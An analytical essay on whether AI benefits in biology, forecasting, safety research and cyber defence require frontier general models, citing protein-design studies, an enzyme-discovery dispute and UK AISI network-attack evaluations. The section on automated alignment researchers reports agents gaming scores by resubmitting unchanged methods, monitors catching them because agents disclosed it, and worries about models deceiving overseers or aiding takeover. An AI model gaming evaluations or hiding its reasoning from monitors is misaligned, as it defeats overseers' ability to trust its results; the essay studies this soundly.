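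Larger models don't always do better. *C3P* reports how well several models identify bacterial genes that switch on together. PromoGen2, with 149 million parameters, scored about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which is nearly fifty times larger. PromoGen2 specialises in promoters, the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active, and this specialisation seems to have made up for its smaller size on this task.

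Models that add little to general AI capabilities may still be dangerous, because a tool that helps design a treatment may also help someone design something harmful. The American government recognised this in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order's reporting rules covered models trained mainly on biological sequences if their training used more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for general models was a thousand times higher. AIwire's *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025) reports that Evo 2's developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. This precaution is limited because Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so others can train it further.

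### The Virtual Lab

Research agents do need a general model, since they have to read papers, write code and decide what to try next. The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The team, from Stanford University and the research centre CZ Biohub San Francisco, wanted nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus.

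A person gave the problem to an agent acting as principal investigator, the head of a laboratory. This agent created three others to act as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and another agent acted as a critic. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) says the agents themselves preferred nanobodies to full antibodies, on the grounds that software models smaller proteins more reliably.

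*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure the agents built. It started from four known nanobodies, because the agents judged that improving these was more practical than inventing new ones. A protein language model from the ESM family scored possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that handles several proteins at once, predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein. Rosetta then refined the fit and estimated how strongly the two would bind. The agents combined the three results into a weighted score, kept the best candidates and mutated them again. After a few days, they had 92 designs.

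People contributed about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. That figure understates their part, because they also chose the problem, told the agents to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test, and connected software the agents asked for. People also did all the physical work of producing the nanobodies and measuring whether they bound.

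Bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins, so most of the mutations hadn't ruined the nanobodies. Two designs, each with four mutations, gained a useful new ability. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. The other bound to JN.1, which its parent couldn't do, and bound better to the Wuhan strain. Before either can become a treatment, as Kim and colleagues point out, researchers still have to test whether it stops the virus from infecting cells, how the body processes it and whether it is safe.

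GPT-4o, an older general model, was evidently good enough to choose a sensible strategy and assemble the tools. Giving its agents specialist roles also helped, since Kim and colleagues report that teams without such roles repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a plan. The narrow tools probably limited the results more than GPT-4o did. All 92 designs were selected using the tools' scores, yet only two gained binding to a new variant, and nobody could tell which two before laboratory testing. A stronger general model might have found a better strategy, but the study didn't test one.

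### Protein design with frontier models

The best evidence about stronger agents comes from Anthropic. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a protein to block or activate it. The models received the names of 16 targets, a reading list, a cloud-computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run such a project. They then worked for 24 to 48 hours without scientific guidance.

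For each target, Claude chose which part of the surface to aim at and installed open-source narrow models to design proteins. One kind generated a protein's shape, another found a sequence that would fold into it, and a third predicted whether the result would bind. Claude delivered 30 ranked designs per target, and two outside laboratories made and tested them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one design that bound.

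The three main runs had 13 usable targets in common:

| Model | Way of working | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | A separate 24-hour session for each target | 143 of 390 | 36.7% |

Replacing Opus 4.8 with the generally stronger Mythos Preview raised the hit rate by four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with this many designs. Giving Mythos Preview a separate session for each target raised it by ten points. Those sessions also had 2.8 times as much money per target for running the narrow tools, so Shanehsazzadeh couldn't separate the benefit of focusing on one target from that of the larger budget. Twelve designs from Opus 4.8 bound to TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation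 on which several other design efforts have failed, while none from Mythos Preview did. Each kind of run happened only once, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is better at the task.

The narrow tools also limited how well Claude could choose among its designs. Its rankings were useful, with 49% of its first choices binding, but they were no better than the prediction scores it had largely relied on. Those scores did little to predict failure. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it, though they scored almost as high as designs for much easier targets.

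The difference between Claude's 27% and the Virtual Lab's two successes in 92 can't all be credited to better general models, because the tasks and tools also differed. The Virtual Lab started from existing nanobodies and tried to restore binding that the virus had evolved to escape. Claude designed new proteins against mostly well-studied targets, using several narrow models that didn't exist when the Virtual Lab did its work.

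Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) calculates from a public collection of designs that a typical hit rate today is 10–15%. The testing laboratory Adaptyv writes that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Shanehsazzadeh, however, ran no parallel project with human experts and doesn't claim that Claude would beat experts who had the same tools and budget.

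Open competitions provide a rougher comparison. For a protein on the surface of Nipah virus, 19 of Claude's 90 designs bound (21%), compared with 69 of 666 competition entries (10%). But the best competition entries bound more tightly, and Claude's reading list included the competition's results. On TREM2, an easier target, an automated workflow from outside Anthropic, built around one narrow design model, produced nine binders from ten designs. The top ten designs from each of Claude's three runs included ten, nine and ten binders. At least for that target, the simpler set-up left almost no room for improvement.

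Anthropic has released the prompts, so others could run them on an older general model to see how much of Claude's success depended on being near the frontier. Some evidence already suggests that tools can make up for a good deal of what a model lacks. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, an agent with a large collection of biology tools. Biomni was right about 85% of the time when diagnosing a patient from a full genome, compared with 5% for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. The gap was smaller on a set of hard exam questions, where Biomni scored 17.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 6% alone and 12.2% when it could look things up.

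Research agents raise more concern about capability spillover than the narrow tools they operate. About two-thirds of Shanehsazzadeh's prompt dealt with skills such as delegating work, pacing a budget and checking results. A model that improves at these through biology projects could apply them to AI research, which also involves long experiments and large computing budgets. His team refined the prompt without changing the models' parameters, so the study itself didn't train those skills into Claude. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's new biology group does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. What the group learns can therefore go into later general models.

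### The disputed enzyme discovery

That announcement, on 23 September 2026, presented the biology group's first discovery, which concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples and told them to search DNA databases for interesting new ones. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimated that an expert would have needed weeks or months.

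One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a series of short DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days that his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, says he came across the enzymes in 2022 and a company he had advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. His group hadn't published its findings but had shared drafts and other details with Claude while using it for coding and writing. He says the group had also found the repeats more than a year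 earlier, partly by analysing the experimental data that Claude later used.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims credit for recognising the pattern around it. There is no public evidence that Mestre's work reached the model.

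Mestre instead thinks the search probably relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests, he told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and domain experts. Anthropic hasn't described its exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the authors' knowledge narrowed the search.

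If Mestre's account is right, people had found the enzymes before Anthropic released the first Claude model in 2023, and had found the repeats before the 2026 search, with some help from older models. The frontier agents would then have added speed, which can still be valuable, and the announcement may have made the system public sooner than Mestre's group would have. But the agents would have made much less difference than if nobody else had known about the system.

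Finding out what the system does is now the hard part. Human scientists carry out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, and the early ones only suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". A defender who used similar agents to search for unfamiliar viruses would face the same problem, although this discovery isn't itself a biosecurity tool. The agents might flag a suspicious sequence within a day, but a laboratory would still have to establish whether it was dangerous.

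### When laboratories and trials set the pace

When designs are more likely to work, a laboratory has to test fewer of them. If each design has an independent chance *h* of binding, a team needs about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *h*) designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 29 designs at a hit rate of 10% and ten at 27%. Real designs aren't independent, as the 90 failures on MBP show. More importantly, laboratories can test many designs side by side, so testing ten instead of 29 saves money but perhaps little time. Anthropic says that laboratory validation still takes weeks.

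The company's chemistry experiment shows a similar delay. Claude Opus 5 analysed raw data from two instruments that measure a compound's identity and purity, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other, and its results closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum for one instrument, but its finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. That delay is normal for a laboratory that handles molecules one at a time and has other work to do. An agent that starts immediately could save most of those four days, but an older model might do so just as well if it can read the files.

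Poorly organised data can also hold back a strong model. For example, Anthropic says an agent using public genetic databases can mistake a partial genome for a complete one, or miss records because laboratories label them inconsistently. It argues that even powerful agents need better data infrastructure for work such as outbreak response. Cleaning up a database helps every model that uses it, including older ones, without anyone having to train a stronger model.

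Automation could relieve some of the pressure on laboratories. Adaptyv says its automated equipment runs experiments many times faster and more cheaply than scientists handling samples by hand. But automation suits standard tests better than unfamiliar experiments. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost instinctively.

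Trials and manufacture are usually the slowest stages of developing a new vaccine or drug. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. The American regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Trials and the build-up of production filled most of that time, so a model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

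That design was quick because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. If no vaccine has worked against a pathogen so far, finding a workable design may be the slowest step, and a stronger model could help much more. Such a model could also save time by proposing candidates that fail less often in trials. The protein-design results can't yet show this, because the laboratories measured only whether Claude's 354 binders attached to their targets, not whether any had a useful effect.

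## Do tools for forecasting and safety research depend on general reasoning?

Tools for forecasting, strategy and AI safety research need sound judgment on questions whose answers people can rarely check quickly, and it is hard to teach a model such judgment in only one field. A programmer can quickly test whether a patch stops a crash, and a laboratory can find out within weeks whether a designed protein binds. Someone who advises a government on a new AI system may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

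AI developers need the same judgment. They have to decide which ideas justify an expensive training run, and whether a promising result from a small model will hold for a large one. A model that helps safety researchers make such choices could also help developers of the next frontier model. This makes capability spillover harder to avoid here than in biology, where much of the work can be done with narrow models.

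### How well models forecast

Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to measure. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A single question reveals little about a forecaster's skill. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21 and one who says 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better. But the worse forecaster still gets the better score on 30% of such questions, and the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 of them. Developers can use the Brier score as a verifiable reward, but it is much noisier than a test that a patch passes or fails. To avoid waiting for events, they can train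 on questions that have already resolved, provided the model hasn't seen the answers.

AI models have become better at forecasting as their general capabilities have improved. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and lower is better. In the October 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. Both GPT models are general-purpose, so most of the improvement between them probably came from general progress.

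Targeted training can partly make up for weaker general ability. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, supplying news headlines with each question. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's much stronger o1. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. However, the model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, a far larger general model. The result suggests that a forecaster can be small and cheap, but it doesn't show that forecasting is independent of general reasoning.

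Scaffolds also help. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a contest in which people and programs forecast the same events. Its scaffold divides each question among general models from several developers. These results are more than a year old, and frontier models have become much stronger since. Contest questions also tend to resolve within months, so a high rank is weak evidence of skill at questions such as whether a safety method will still work on a model ten times larger.

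### Proposals to speed up judgment

Some safety researchers deliberately want to improve this kind of judgment. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a future in which people hand over almost all safety research and strategy to AI systems, perhaps in a hurry because rivals are close behind. They would prefer systems only slightly above the minimum ability for the job, since they expect more capable systems to be more likely to deceive people without getting caught.

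Companies mostly train the skills they can sell and measure, so AI systems might become excellent at AI research long before anyone could rely on them for a messy conceptual question about safety. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to speed up the arrival of AI that can fully automate safety work, relative to the arrival of more dangerous abilities. The relevant skills include conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, weighing evidence and making strategic decisions with little feedback.

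They suggest starting training with subjects that call for this judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting and games with a lot of uncertainty. Developers would test which subjects improve the skills they want, then train on those at a larger scale. Where answers are hard to score, developers could pay people to grade them.

Greenblatt and Stastny want to avoid bringing dangerous abilities forward, but accept that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They are less keen on making AI systems more useful in general, because that would clearly speed up AI progress.

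Suppose AI could fully automate safety work in 24 months and a dangerous ability would arrive in 20. If a project brings safety automation forward by six months and the dangerous ability by one, they arrive in 18 and 19 months, so safety automation comes first. If the project instead brings the dangerous ability forward by five months, that ability arrives in 15 months and still comes first.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, hopes that AI systems with good enough strategic judgment might see that it is too dangerous for AI to start designing its own successors, and help people arrange a pause. He had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier to teach because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and a model can build on simpler kinds of planning. But he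 warns that better strategy could help AI systems take over if they are misaligned, meaning that they don't reliably pursue what people intend.

Several commenters on Dai's proposal doubted that anyone could develop strategic judgment separately from general capability. One expected the two to improve mostly together. Another thought strategic judgment was so close to what developers already pursue that it would improve anyway, so a project to speed it up would do little good or harm. A third pointed out that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now and lack only the means to coordinate. If that is right, an AI system with the same insight wouldn't produce a pause unless it also had more influence than they do.

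### The objection that the skills overlap

A critic of such proposals argued in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold AI back in both safety research and AI research. Models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. Progress on any of these would probably speed up AI research too, leaving less time for work that can't be sped up, such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips.

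Choosing a narrower skill might not solve the problem, because gains in one kind of reasoning tend to carry over to others. Training on logic puzzles made a small model better at competition mathematics, and the simple prompting trick of asking models to think step by step helped lead to today's reasoning models. If a safety group found a way to get a model to do better philosophy, a company might use the same method to get better research ideas. The critic accepts that philosophy is less useful to AI research than general reasoning is, but doubts that a model can be good at philosophy without being good at other kinds of messy thinking.

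Supporters sometimes answer that a small project can hardly affect a field in which companies have already invested so much. The critic replies that they can't consistently make all of these claims:

- safety-relevant reasoning is easy to improve, and companies have neglected it;
- the same reasoning is useful for AI research;
- companies have already found all the easy improvements to AI research.

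If the first two claims are true, the third is false, because the neglected skill is itself an easy improvement. Saying that the progress would have come anyway doesn't help either, because that also makes the benefit count for less.

The critic also doubts that people hold back from handing safety research to AI because it lacks skill. Models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, so people would have reason to distrust even a model that was brilliant at research. Stronger models will probably bring the missing skills anyway. On this view, safety researchers should work directly on making models trustworthy, although some of that work also makes models more useful. The critic isn't confident that the proposals would do harm on balance, and would reconsider if someone demonstrated a method that improves a narrow skill and has no wider use.

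### What supporters can answer

Supporters can deny that the overlap is large. Someone trying to make a model better at programming can train it, check its score and try again, so repeated testing can replace judgment. Someone asking whether a model would stay honest if it had much more power has no such score. Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to favour skills with fast feedback and to neglect judgment in fields where feedback isn't fast. A skill could then be both neglected and easy to improve, provided it helped safety research much more than AI research.

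This answer is hard to reconcile with their own training plan. Practice at forecasting is useful to them only if it carries over to safety research, and they expect training to transfer substantially between subjects by the time AI is strong enough for a handover. For their answer to hold, the skill must carry over from predicting elections to understanding deceptive AI without helping much with the choice of experiments for the next frontier model. Developers could test for this by measuring progress on both AI research tasks and safety tasks, then drop any training subject that improved both equally.

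Supporters of an early handover also reply that people may not have enough time to solve the problem in any case. Suppose a rival is three months away from rapid self-improvement, and people would need between 25 and 125 years to do the research needed to manage the danger. That is 100 to 500 times as long as they would have, so losing a month matters much less than having AI systems that can do the work. But the numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks governments could delay the rival for several years will value the month more.

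### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Current models can automate some safety research if benchmarks can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

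For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and shared the result with the other four. A monitoring model read the code first and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

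A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If training raised a model's benchmark result from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the method closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half the gap. The study combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, the score was zero.

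The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues excluded methods that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but a method could have damaged skills they didn't measure.

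For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the checks on general skills.

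The agents had a large advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. On deception, for example, Anthropic compares the agents' best method, which closed 82% of the gap in one run, with the average of six human proposals, which was 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and point out that researchers at frontier companies might have done better with more time and resources.

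The results are stronger evidence that the agents can run experiments quickly and cheaply than that they have deep insight. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. The agents mostly refined published methods, and 98% of their proposals for reducing sycophancy used the same method, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but all of them had read the human literature.

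Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which future models might not do.

The study leaves out the research for which Greenblatt and Stastny most want better judgment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people struggle to check. AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and benchmarks would miss any kind of error that nobody had thought to test for. A company might then train a dangerous successor, believing it was safe.

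Little in the agents' procedure is specific to safety. Given programming benchmarks instead of deception ones, the same agents could look for ways to make models better programmers. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capability because feedback on capability is easier to get, while the more serious failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. Automated research may therefore speed up AI development more than it speeds up the safety work that matters most.

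### Would an older model have been enough?

The main results all come from Opus 4.8, so they don't show how much the agents' success depended on a strong model. In an earlier study, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the different task of finding ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. An older model could evidently be used as a researcher, but the two models can't be compared fairly because their tasks differed.

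In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

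This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But two points on the index is a small difference, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same automated audit that produced the scores. The result doesn't show that a model from a year or two earlier could do the same work.

The scaffold also matters. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and stopping the agents from reading each other's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. An older model with a good scaffold might therefore achieve some of the same gains. Anthropic has released the scaffold, so other researchers could test this by running the same search with older and open-weight models.

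### Tools that need little general reasoning

Other tools improve people's judgment without a strong model. Content provenance, for example, shows where a photograph or recording came from. A camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint still matches the image. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails unless editing software adds a signed record of the change.

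The whole process uses standard cryptography and gives AI developers nothing to train on. People can still strip the record from a file, many cameras don't create one, and a genuine photograph of a staged event will pass verification. Wider adoption would help with the first two problems, but a stronger model wouldn't fix any of them.

Prediction aggregation combines forecasts from several people or models, and much of its benefit comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. Whenever forecasters disagree, their average forecast scores better than they do on average, because its squared error equals their average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Here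 the variance is about 0.027, which is the difference between 0.117 and 0.09.

An organiser can improve on a simple average by giving more weight to people with good records, again without a language model. The forecasts can also come from several older models. But averaging can't correct a mistake that every forecaster shares, and models trained on similar data may share many mistakes.

Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, so their choice of projects matters. Its suggestions include collecting examples of bad decisions to train models on and designing better interfaces for existing tools. The training data could improve a general model, while a better interface mainly helps people use the models they already have. A forecasting service that officials understand and trust may do more good than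 a slightly more accurate one that they ignore.

Even with such a service, someone has to decide which questions to ask. An aggregation tool can estimate the chance that a law will pass or that a model will reach a given score by a given date, but it can't detect that everyone is worrying about the wrong danger. A tool that could do that would need much of the general judgment that AI developers also want.

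## Must defenders match the strongest models attackers can use?

A bank that secures its code with an older AI model may still be hacked by an attacker who has a newer one. This worry is the basis of the parity argument for building ever stronger AI. The argument has four steps, and each can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers get stronger models. | Developers may keep the strongest models away from attackers, at least for a while. |
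| Stronger models find flaws that older ones miss. | The extra skill may lie mostly in exploiting flaws that older models can also find. |
| Defenders therefore need models at least as strong. | Defenders have other advantages, and can block some attacks without knowing about the flaw. |
| Someone must therefore keep building stronger models. | Defenders may only need access to a model that already exists. |

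### Attacks that earlier models couldn't complete

The best public evidence that newer models make attackers stronger comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

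AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this attack. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also finished an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the attack on this network after an older one had failed.

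| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
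| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

With ten attempts per model, three successes against none could be luck. The contrast on Zero Energy is much clearer.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network for intruders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that a larger budget or a human operator could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

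Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A separate test suggests that models are improving faster at breaking into networks than at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could put real systems at risk, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An organisation that monitors its network may therefore still catch an intruder whose model is better than its own.

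Only one of the roughly fifteen security benchmarks behind Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explicitly tests defence. Most measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on those benchmarks (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), but that lead doesn't show how strong a model a defender needs.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just given many companies free credits to search for flaws, so an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same search budget.

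A paper summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compares 13 American companies that received Mythos Preview with companies that didn't. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws when the comparison group was 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when it was 26 large firms from elsewhere. Both figures include any effect of the credits and extra attention from security staff.

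Fort argues that defenders seldom need to build attacks, so an older model may be enough for them if the newer model's main advantage is in exploiting flaws. The argument is weaker for flaws that look too minor to fix. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies in Project Glasswing, noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Defenders who know that attackers have such a model may have to fix flaws they would once have ignored.

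### How soon attackers get comparable models

An attacker who wants to use a strong model without supervision can download an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

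These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks, because it has few networks to test on.

Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's index of security skill to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's security skills during 2027. The lag may be shorter on general skill. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

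A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that frontier models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can complete tasks about 55% as long (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI's tasks were too short to measure them properly.

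Direct comparisons also vary in the size of the gap they find. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. In later tests by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% of its objectives in two simulated networks, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

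Attackers can also try to misuse closed models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that when it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight attempts. In practice, the developer can ban the attacker's account or fix the weakness. It can't do either for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

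In a joint warning on 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief took this to mean that models capable of serious attacks were months from being widely available. The agencies didn't say that, though AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag would support such a forecast.

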